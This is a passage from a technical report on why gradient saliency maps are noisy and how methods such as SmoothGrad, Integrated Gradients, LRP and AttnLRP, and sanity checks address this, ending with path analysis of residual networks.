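The network starts out linear, so its gradient is the same for every input. Training then makes the two halves differ, and the rectifiers begin to make the network nonlinear. On CIFAR-10, plain networks with this initialisation did about as well as residual networks at depths of up to 198 layers. At that depth, an ordinary plain network did worse than a linear classifier, which gets about 40% right.

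This is fairly good evidence that shattering is a large part of the problem, perhaps also in the plain 34-layer network of He and colleagues. But the "looks linear" networks also started from orthogonal weight matrices, which earlier work had found to help very deep linear networks, and the networks they were compared with did not. So we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from preventing shattering.

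### Turning the gradient into a picture

The gradient with respect to the input is also the basis of the simplest heatmap. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels. There, the size of a pixel's weight tells us how important the pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but for very small changes to one particular photograph it behaves almost as if it were, and the gradient supplies the weights. Each pixel has three colour channels, so they took the largest of the three gradients, ignoring the sign:

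$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}} \right|$$

Here $S$ is the score of the chosen class and $I_{ijc}$ is the value of colour channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$. In the resulting saliency map, the brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score the most. Computing the map takes one backward pass.

These maps contain information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues used maps from a network trained only on class labels to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was also trained on object locations. However, the maps are speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background and dark ones over the object.

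Shattering would account for at least some of this. If the gradient changes almost at random between photographs that look the same, so does the map, and we can't learn much about the photograph from its details. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed the 16-layer VGG network consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. They point out that an explanation based on this gradient would inherit its noise.

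Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, made a similar measurement on a smaller scale. They gradually added imperceptible noise to a photograph and tracked one pixel's gradient. The network classified every version correctly, but the pixel's gradient varied widely, even relative to the largest gradient in the image.

These observations don't fully explain the speckle, because shattering is a difference between the gradients for two inputs, while speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels in the gradient for one image. A linear classifier with random weights has the same gradient for every photograph, so its gradients don't shatter, but its saliency map is pure speckle. This example may be relevant to real networks, because *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) finds that random networks of a fixed depth behave very much like random linear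 functions, though it leaves open whether trained networks do too.

### Four explanations for the speckle

By 2019, researchers had proposed many ways to clean up saliency maps, most of them based on a theory about what caused the noise. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complained that nobody had properly tested these theories. They discussed three and proposed a fourth.

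The speckle might be truthful, because the network really does rely on scattered pixels. Or it might come from discontinuous gradients, as Smilkov and colleagues conjectured. ReLUs and max pooling make the gradient jump, and the map records whatever value it happens to have at one exact point. (The next section covers the obvious remedy, which is to average over nearby points, as well as methods such as relevance propagation that change the backward pass.)

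Saturation is a different kind of problem. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a feature $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although removing the feature would reduce the score to 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists this as a basic weakness of gradient maps. Saturation can make important pixels dark, but it doesn't explain why unimportant ones are bright.

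Kim and colleagues attributed the noise to irrelevant features leaking through the network. A ReLU passes on any positive sum, whether or not the feature behind it matters for the class. When a patch of background activates a unit, the gradient can flow back through that unit, so background pixels get a value too.

In their main test, Kim and colleagues checked whether the speckle in saliency maps marks pixels the network actually uses. They replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on the result. The patch was useless for the task, and accuracy hardly changed, but the saliency maps were clearly not zero there. They concluded that saliency maps can highlight irrelevant pixels, but cautioned that this does not mean all of the noise is irrelevant.

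This depends on what we want the map to show. A gradient by definition measures the effect of very small changes, so the network's score really was sensitive to the patch. In the version of the test with numerical results, the patch was also the same in every image, so training did not penalize sensitivity to it. Convolutional filters that are useful elsewhere in the image will also respond in the corner. The experiment does show that a pixel can be bright in the map without carrying any information about the class.

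To support their own explanation, Kim and colleagues switched off activations in the middle layers for 100 correctly classified images. Switching off those on the object hurt the correct class much more than switching off those on the background. Yet in the feature maps they looked at, background features seemed to get through about as often as object features. They judged this by eye and left the counting for later. They also followed the gradient backwards through Inception v4, a deep ImageNet classifier, and saw faint background noise near the output build up towards the input. Of their evidence, this bears most directly on depth, but they also judged it by eye.

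### Testing whether bright pixels matter

Kim and colleagues also tested the saliency map without relying on visual judgment. They blanked out the pixels with the largest gradients, trained new networks on the altered images and measured how far accuracy fell. Averaged over different amounts of blanking, the score was 0.5568 (lower is better). Blanking out pixels at random gave 0.5562, so the saliency map was no better than chance.

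In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) trained some networks on only the image pixels that were brightest in each image's saliency map, and others on only the darkest. For residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the darkest pixels gave better accuracy whenever they kept fewer than 40% of the pixels. Retraining shows which pixels are informative, but the original network may have used others.

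Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, so the half that determines the label is known. The digit is placed at random on the top or bottom. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, yet the gradient maps highlighted both halves. When the digit was always on top, the maps highlighted only the digit.

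Shah and colleagues' explanation is that the gradient marks where a digit appears in other images as well as where it is in this one. They proved that this can happen in a very wide network with a single hidden layer. This produces a misplaced highlight more than speckle, but a gradient map can therefore mislead badly even in a network far too shallow for its gradients to shatter.

One explanation for the speckle itself is max pooling. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gradient in a ResNet-50 consists of fine detail, and found that the amount jumped at each max-pooling step. In the backward pass, max pooling sends the whole gradient to the largest activation in each small neighbourhood and nothing to the others, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Average pooling, which shares the gradient evenly, produced much less of it.

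An untrained ResNet-50 had a similar pattern, so most of this noise seems to come from the architecture rather than training. Muzellec and colleagues also removed the fine detail from the gradient and used the rest to predict how the output would respond to small changes in the image. These predictions were almost as good as those from the full gradient. This is probably the best evidence that much of the speckle is unimportant to what the network does, at least in networks that shrink their feature maps in this way.

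### What training changes

Balduzzi and colleagues proved their theorems for random starting weights, but the noisy maps that people complain about come from trained networks. They expected shattering to decrease during training and left its effect on training as an open problem. The barbell video and the single pixel show gradients changing quickly in trained networks, but each is one example, and neither compares networks of different depths.

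A ReLU network divides its input space into regions. The gradient is constant inside each region and jumps at the borders, so one way to study shattering in trained networks is to count these jumps. In the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and Balduzzi and colleagues identified this growth as a source of shattering. A specially built network with only 34 units can produce a zigzag with 1,024 teeth. But in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found that small random changes to the weights ruin such constructions. They proved that a line through the input space of a random network crosses, on average, a number of regions proportional to the number of units. In small networks trained to read handwritten digits, the count dipped early in training and then recovered, never moving far from the number of units.

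This doesn't affect the theorems, because the path-counting proof doesn't depend on exponentially many regions, but it does make the worst case a poor description of ordinary networks. Training may also reduce the number of regions near the training data, where it matters most. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites experiments in which this number dropped significantly late in training.

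Even the number of jumps can be misleading, because a jump may be tiny. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, trained 18-layer residual networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10. The number of regions, and so of jumps, kept rising with width. But the output's deviation from a straight line, measured on the way from one image to another, rose at first and then fell, so the widest networks behaved more smoothly than some narrower ones.

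Some of the initial randomness probably survives training. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) builds on the finding that, in directions where the training data never vary, the gradient depends mainly on the starting weights. Two networks that learn the same task from different starting weights should then have almost unrelated gradients in those directions, and the paper proves a version of this for a simple two-layer network. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, so a saliency map may contain a good deal of noise from the starting weights.

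Training also strongly affects how noisy a network's saliency maps are. Adversarial training uses images altered slightly to mislead the network. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) shows maps from ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with and without this method. Ordinary training gives a noisy map, while adversarial training gives a sparse one with most pixels dark. Both networks have the same depth, so depth alone can't explain the noise.

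The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ can move the score by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. Training against such attacks penalizes this sum, which tends to push many of the gradients to zero. Lunk and colleagues prove a related result for two-layer networks, in the limit of many units and very small attacks. Adversarially trained networks did much better in Shah and colleagues' tests, and on BlockMNIST their gradients highlighted only the digit. But a clean map from such a network describes that network, not the original one someone wanted to understand. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that the sharper maps are sometimes brittle.

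The dispute is still open. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls it uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or only the limits of the method. None of these studies of trained networks plots the correlation between gradients against depth, before and after training, and compares it with the noise in the maps, which would directly test the role of shattering.

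## Averaging gradients and changing the rules of the backward pass

The two main ways to get a cleaner map from a network with shattered gradients are to average gradients computed at many points, or to compute the gradient once but change how the backward pass treats certain layers. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) sorts the published remedies into the same two groups. Averaging works on any differentiable network but is slow. Changing the rules takes little more computation than a single backward pass, but someone has to choose the rules, and a bad choice can produce a sharp picture that reflects little of what the network learned.

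### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to a photograph $n$ times, computes a saliency map $M$ for each copy and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

If the gradient's fluctuations are uncorrelated across copies, averaging 50 copies shrinks them about sevenfold and leaves the common part unchanged. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 copies, and they got the best-looking maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. They judged the maps by eye and allowed that the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

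The average of signed gradients is the gradient of the network's average score over the noisy copies. SmoothGrad therefore describes a blurred version of the network, and a clean map of that version may not be faithful to the original network. The noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the result "inherent noise" and estimates that it makes up as much as 12.62% of a SmoothGrad map.

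Too little noise is a problem as well. If every noisy copy lands in the same linear region of a ReLU network, every copy has the same gradient and averaging changes nothing. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, used this to explain results from a variant called SmoothTaylor. It multiplies each gradient by the distance between the photograph $x$ and the noisy copy $z$:

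$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(x_i - z_i^{(r)}\right)\frac{\partial f(z^{(r)})}{\partial x_i}$$

They tested the maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by replacing the highest-ranked patches with random pixels and plotting the network's score as patches were replaced. The area under this curve is lower when the map ranks the important patches highest. For a 152-layer residual network and 100 noisy copies, the area was 23.00 at a noise level of 0.0001, 20.83 at 0.3 and 24.48 at 2.

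The pattern fits the explanation, though Goh and colleagues did not count how many regions the copies reached. SmoothTaylor also has a problem at low noise that SmoothGrad does not. If the gradient is the same for every copy, SmoothTaylor's formula reduces to that gradient times the average displacement, which is a random number close to zero, while SmoothGrad would return the raw gradient. Too little noise may therefore harm SmoothGrad less than the bad score at 0.0001 suggests.

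The right amount of noise depends on the photograph, because linear regions differ in size. When Goh and colleagues searched for the best noise level for each photograph, the area fell to 19.30. But the search minimised the same area, so some of the improvement was guaranteed.

### Averaging along a line

Averaging nearby gradients doesn't help much with saturation, where the score is flat all around the photograph. For this, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, to the photograph $x$:

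$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The score of the saturated feature from the previous section reaches 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. On the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the score.

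This is an example of completeness. The values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the score for the photograph and the score for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up a slope along a path gives the total change in height. A program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, which is usually accurate to within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. Users can check the sum and add points if it is off.

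The method has helped find bugs. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts the activity of molecules and noticed that several atoms got identical values despite having different neighbours. They traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends Integrated Gradients mainly with axioms, on the grounds that no experiment could tell a bad map from a bad network. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks that give the same output for every input to have the same maps. The paper also proves that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such proofs fix the class of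 methods and the path in advance.

Sundararajan and colleagues also give a case where the axioms don't settle which attribution method to use. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the entire output of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line between those points. A method that averages over the orders in which the inputs could change assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that choosing between these answers is "somewhat subjective".

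The baseline causes more trouble in practice. A pixel that matches it gets a value of zero, so a map made with a black baseline can't highlight a black object. Goh and colleagues found that the maps mostly failed to highlight dark objects. Averaging over 20 random-noise baselines improved the score in their patch test from 22.87 to 21.02 on the 152-layer network, but noise images are as unlike real photographs as black ones are.

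Completeness also doesn't guarantee that the highest-ranked pixels form a recognisable object. Samek and colleagues removed pixels in order of importance and filled the gaps from their surroundings. The score fell fastest at first when Integrated Gradients ranked the pixels. With 10% of its pixels removed, a photograph of a dog had lost most of its score but still looked almost intact, so the method had in effect produced an adversarial example. The output did depend on those pixels, but the network was oversensitive to them.

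### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

The simplest changes to the backward pass affect only the ReLU. In ordinary backpropagation, a unit passes its gradient back only if the unit was active in the forward pass. In deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus used to project features down to pixels, a unit passes the signal back only if the signal is positive, whether or not the unit was active. In guided backpropagation, a unit passes the signal back only if the signal is positive and the unit was active.

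Discarding negative values removes much of the cancellation that makes gradient maps look messy. Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, although it often failed on photographs with a uniform background. It was also the worst at distinguishing two objects in the same photograph, which is a bad sign for a method meant to explain the score of one class.

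### Sharing out the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes back shares of the output score instead of gradients. Each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to how much each one contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

A unit with inputs of 1 and 2 and weights of 3 and −1 receives contributions of 3 and −2, so its output is 1. If the unit's relevance is also 1, the first input receives a relevance of 3 and the second receives −2. The total is still 1, and without biases it is preserved at every layer down to the pixels. Samek and colleagues compare this conservation to Kirchhoff's laws, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

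This basic rule does little to reduce shattering. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, cite a proof that, in a ReLU network without biases, the rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by its ordinary gradient. Shares can also become huge when contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight were −1.49, the contributions would be 3 and −2.98 and the output only 0.02, so the first input would receive 150 times the unit's output. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, blame such near-zero sums for the poor maps they got from the basic rule on VGG.

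Most applications therefore modify the rule. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs some relevance wherever the evidence is weak or contradictory. The alpha-beta rule shares out positive and negative contributions separately, with fixed totals for each. The gamma rule enlarges the positive weights by a factor of $1+\gamma$ before computing the shares. For the unit above, with its original weights, these rules give:

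| Rule | Share of input 1 | Share of input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 0.25 | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 2 and β = −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

In the near-cancelling case, the gamma rule gives about 0.04 and −0.02 instead of 3 and −2.98.

Samek and colleagues, some of whom helped to invent LRP, show that the gamma rule amounts to a smoothed version of the chain rule, so it has some of the effect of SmoothGrad but needs only one backward pass. On the 16-layer VGG network, they computed 204 LRP maps per second, against 5.8 for Integrated Gradients with 25 gradient evaluations per map. But LRP did better in their pixel-removal test on VGG than on the 50-layer residual network, a difference they attribute to VGG's simpler structure. Users also have to choose the rules and constants, and the table shows how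 much the result depends on them.

### Rules for transformers

Transformers contain several operations for which the older rules work badly, and normalisation is the clearest case. Doubling a vector doesn't change its normalised version, so the gradient along the vector is practically zero. Multiplying the inputs by their gradients and adding up the results therefore gives almost nothing, and nearly all the relevance disappears. In 2022, Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed treating the denominator as a constant during the backward pass. Normalisation then multiplies each number by a fixed factor, and the relevance passes through unchanged.

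LRP handles smooth nonlinearities similarly. Each has one input and one output, so all of the relevance goes to that input. In a gradient program, the ratio of output to input, treated as a constant, replaces the slope. For example, the SiLU function, common in language models, has an output of about −0.28 at an input of −1.28. This is its minimum, so the slope is zero and an ordinary gradient stops there. The ratio is 0.22, so relevance still gets through. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers left out this step and used relevance rules only inside attention.

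Many MLPs also contain a gate, which multiplies the outputs of two branches. If the branches output 2 and 3, the product is 6. Multiplying each branch's output by its gradient assigns 6 to each branch, which counts the product twice. The relevance rule splits the product equally, assigning 3 to each branch.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) combined these rules and extended them to attention. The output of attention is a sum of terms, each an attention weight times a token's value. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each term equally between the weight and the value. The weight's half continues back through the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights. A softmax gives equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so AttnLRP lets a constant term absorb some of the relevance there. CP-LRP, an older method by Ali and colleagues, treats the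 attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values.

Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing parts of the input in two orders, from most to least relevant and the reverse, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves, where a larger area indicates greater faithfulness. They also checked how often the highest-ranked token in a question-answering test belonged to the correct answer.

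| | Image transformer | LLaMA 2, next word | Mixtral, top token correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.80 | 0.18 | 56% |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | −2.22 | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 | 68% |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 7.85 | 50% |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 | 96% |

The averaging methods performed poorly. SmoothGrad did no better than a random ranking on the image transformer and clearly worse than random on next-word prediction.

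On the image transformer, nearly all of the improvement came from the gamma rule, and the new attention rules added only 0.13. In the language models, Achtibat and colleagues saw no noise and didn't use the gamma rule, so it can't explain the gains there. The gain was largest in Mixtral, whose MLPs contain gates and a softmax that chooses between several subnetworks.

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to units inside the network, which allows some direct tests. Achtibat and colleagues gave the small language model Phi-1.5 a sentence about where ice bears live, and it predicted "Arctic". AttnLRP identified a unit in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. After they switched this unit off and amplified another related to sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This supports the interpretation of the two units, but a single example chosen for illustration can't establish how often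 such rankings are right.

Later work has made these rules easier to apply. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes them as input times a modified gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute, and uses the result to measure how strongly a trained forecasting model depends on each input. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules to the elementary operations that a program records for its backward pass, so nobody has to write new rules for each architecture. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier rules left out the relevance of token positions. Later sections cover two methods that rely on similar rules: the R-lens, which turns middle layers into words, and relevance patching, which is used to look for routes between components.

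### Does AttnLRP match the effect of removing a word?

One way to check a relevance score is to remove one word at a time and measure how much the output changes. This leave-one-out test needs a forward pass for every word, so a method that predicted its results from one backward pass would be useful.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) begins by proving that AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance. Suppose the inputs are 2, 3 and 4 and the output is their product, 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first and then multiplies by 4, the rule's equal split gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. In both networks, setting any one input to zero would lower the output by 24.

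No method that satisfies conservation could reproduce these leave-one-out effects exactly, because they add up to 72. But a good method should at least treat the three inputs alike.

To see how much this matters, You and colleagues trained a one-layer attention network without a softmax on handwritten digits and computed its products in two orders. The outputs were the same, but the two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both orders, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so satisfying the axiom did not make them accurate. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this reordering, so the experiment doesn't show how large the problem is there.

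They then tested BERT, a 12-layer language model, on short and long film reviews. The deletion score in the table is again the gap between the results of removing words from least to most relevant and removing them from most to least relevant.

| | Short reviews: correlation with leave-one-out | Short reviews: deletion score | Long reviews: correlation with leave-one-out | Long reviews: deletion score |
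|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On short reviews, CP-LRP matched leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did. You et al. attribute this to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which assumes that attention weights change linearly with the scores. Removing a word can change the scores far too much for that assumption to hold. Treating the weights as fixed, as CP-LRP does, helped most in the middle and late layers. On long reviews, the two methods matched leave-one-out about equally well.

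This is good evidence against treating AttnLRP scores as estimates of what would happen if a word were removed. It is weaker evidence that the scores are wrong in general, because leave-one-out isn't an ideal standard either. If a review calls a film terrible twice, removing one "terrible" may change very little, although the word matters. That could explain why both kinds of LRP had about twice the deletion score of leave-one-out on long reviews. BERT is also small and old, so the comparison may come out differently in current models.

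### Scrambling the network's weights

The best-known criticism of saliency maps, which applies to both averaging and modified rules, is that a map can look convincing simply because the photograph is still recognisable in it. Adebayo and colleagues made this point by running an edge detector on photographs. The detector uses no trained network, yet its output closely resembled some popular saliency maps.

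"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down to the input, and compares the saliency map at each stage with the original. By the end, the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that depends on the learning should have changed substantially. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

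Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, and so did SmoothGrad's maps when the labels were shuffled. Randomizing the weights hardly changed guided backpropagation's maps in any of the networks or datasets. Even with every layer of an Inception v3 image classifier randomized, the map for a picture of a bird still showed the bird clearly. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by Weili Nie and colleagues, which found that guided backpropagation and deconvolution partly reconstruct the input. That would explain why the maps are so sharp but reveal so little about the class.

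The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the values in the maps. The bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, and the correlation between absolute values stayed high. But the signs became scrambled almost at once, and the correlation between signed values fell to about zero. The formula multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, this difference is the photograph itself, so its outline shows through even if the gradients are meaningless. Someone who looked only at brightness could easily mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

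The choice of measure also affected the verdict on Grad-CAM, a coarse heatmap covered later in this report. Adebayo and colleagues counted it as passing. But by SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which failed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a more basic objection, that the result depends on the task. If a photograph contains a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to the object and so produce similar maps. The paper instead uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for a random network. Plain gradients also passed, so the paper found no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

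*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that the outcome also depends on how one randomises the weights. In its experiments, every method that leaves gradients unmodified in the backward pass produced different maps after randomisation. But it suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which would add noise to the gradients. A map might therefore change because the gradients are noisier, whether or not the original map explained anything.

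These failures still matter because a map that looks the same after the weights are scrambled can't show what the network learned from those images. Anyone using guided backpropagation, or an LRP rule that favours positive contributions, should therefore run the test on their own task and compare the maps' signs as well as their brightness.

Passing is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that a map depends on the weights. A map of pure noise computed from the weights would pass easily. Plain gradients also passed, yet when Kim, Seo and colleagues applied a retraining test devised by Sara Hooker and colleagues, the brightest pixels in gradient maps were no more informative than randomly chosen ones. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambles the weights of its own image classifier, finds that the maps change, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees,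 but the test can't support that conclusion.

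## Which paths carry the gradient through a residual network

The gradient that reaches the input of a residual network is a sum over many paths, each of which passes through all, some or none of the blocks. A saliency map shows only this sum. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured the contributions separately and found that nearly all of the gradient came through short paths, which pass through few blocks.

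### Writing out the paths

If block $i$ has the output $y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$, we can start from the output of three blocks and substitute until only the input $y_0$ is left:

$$\begin{aligned} y_3 &= y_2 + f_3(y_2) \\ &= y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big) \end{aligned}$$

Veit and colleagues call this the unravelled view. At each block, a signal can go through $f$ or take the bypass, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths and $n$ blocks give $2^n$. Their main test network had 110 layers in 54 blocks, which gives about 18 quadrillion paths.

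In the backward pass, the paths separate exactly. Suppose each block handles a single number and $g_i$ is the gradient through $f_i$. The gradient through all three blocks is then

$$(1+g_1)(1+g_2)(1+g_3) = 1 + (g_1+g_2+g_3) + (g_1g_2+g_1g_3+g_2g_3) + g_1g_2g_3$$

Each of the eight terms is the gradient along one path. If every $g_i$ is ¼, the total is 1.95, and the path through all three blocks contributes less than 1% of that. In a real network the $g_i$ are Jacobians, but the same expansion holds.

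### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues removed parts of networks trained on CIFAR-10 without retraining them. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing one block from the 110-layer residual network usually had no noticeable effect, though removing one of the few blocks that shrink the feature maps did modest damage. VGG has a single path from input to output, so removing any layer breaks it, whereas removing a residual block leaves half of the paths intact.

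Deleting 10 random blocks out of 54 left only one path in 1,024, yet the error was still around 0.2, about three times that of the intact network but far below the 0.9 expected from guessing. After 20 deletions, performance dropped severely. Swapping pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually as the order changed more.

Deleting blocks destroys a larger share of long paths than of short ones, because a path survives only if none of its blocks are deleted. After 10 deletions, about 8% of the paths through 11 blocks remain, but only 0.04% of those through 27.

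### Measuring the gradient on each path

The average path goes through 27 of the 54 blocks, and more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35. To measure how much gradient paths of each length carry, Veit and colleagues ran a batch of images forward through the whole network and then restricted the backward pass. They picked $k$ blocks at random, sent the gradient only through $f$ in those blocks and only along the bypass in the others, and recorded the gradient's norm at the input. They took 1,000 such samples for each $k$.

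The gradient norm fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Multiplying the average norm by the number of paths of each length gave each length's share of the gradient. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

A simple model gives nearly the same range. Suppose each block passes back a quarter as much gradient as its bypass does. A path through $k$ blocks then has a weight of $(1/4)^k$, and all the paths of that length together have a weight of

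$$\binom{54}{k}\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^k$$

The average length, weighted by gradient, is

$$54 \times \frac{1/4}{1 + 1/4} = 10.8 \text{ blocks}$$

against 27 by plain count. About 97% of the weight falls on paths of 5 to 17 blocks. If blocks and bypasses passed back equal amounts, the average would be 27 again.

Multiplying norms by counts assumes that the gradients from different paths point the same way. If their directions were unrelated, their squared norms would add instead, and the average in this model would drop to 3.2 blocks. The range of 5 to 17 is therefore uncertain, but allowing for such cancellation makes the dominant paths even shorter.

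Veit and colleagues then trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images, so that no path could be longer than 23 blocks and the average length was 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the ordinary network's 6.10%. Long paths were evidently unnecessary for learning this task. They concluded that residual connections avoid vanishing gradients by providing short paths, rather than by carrying the gradient through the full depth of the network.

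### Objections to calling it an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models, usually trained separately, whose predictions are combined into one. Removing a few of the models does little harm. Veit and colleagues claim only that residual networks behave similarly, and they concede that these networks are "not strict ensembles".

No path makes a prediction of its own, and the paths overlap heavily, since each block lies on half of them. The output also isn't the sum of what the separate paths would produce, because each block applies its function to the sum of the signals it receives. Suppose $f_3$ is a ReLU that receives 2 from the bypass and −1 from the previous block. Its output is 1, but if it handled the two signals separately, the results would be 2 and 0, which add up to 2.

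The deletion results have another explanation. If each block makes a small correction to a running total, removing one block will leave the total close to what it was, so the network will still work even if the other corrections depend on each other in a long sequence.

Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested the ensemble idea by building shallow networks with several functions side by side in each block. With 14 layers and 10 functions per block, the error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%. Two versions of the 110-layer residual network with the same number of weights had errors of 6.37% and 6.61%. An 8-layer network with 23 functions per block had an error of 7.37%, so the task did need some depth. The 14-layer result shows that a shallow network can be about as accurate as a deep one, but it doesn't show that the two work in the same way.

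### The curse of depth in language models

A transformer has a residual connection around each attention block and each MLP, so an 80-layer model has $2^{160}$ paths, even without counting attention's links between positions. Recent studies have mostly examined how much the later layers contribute.

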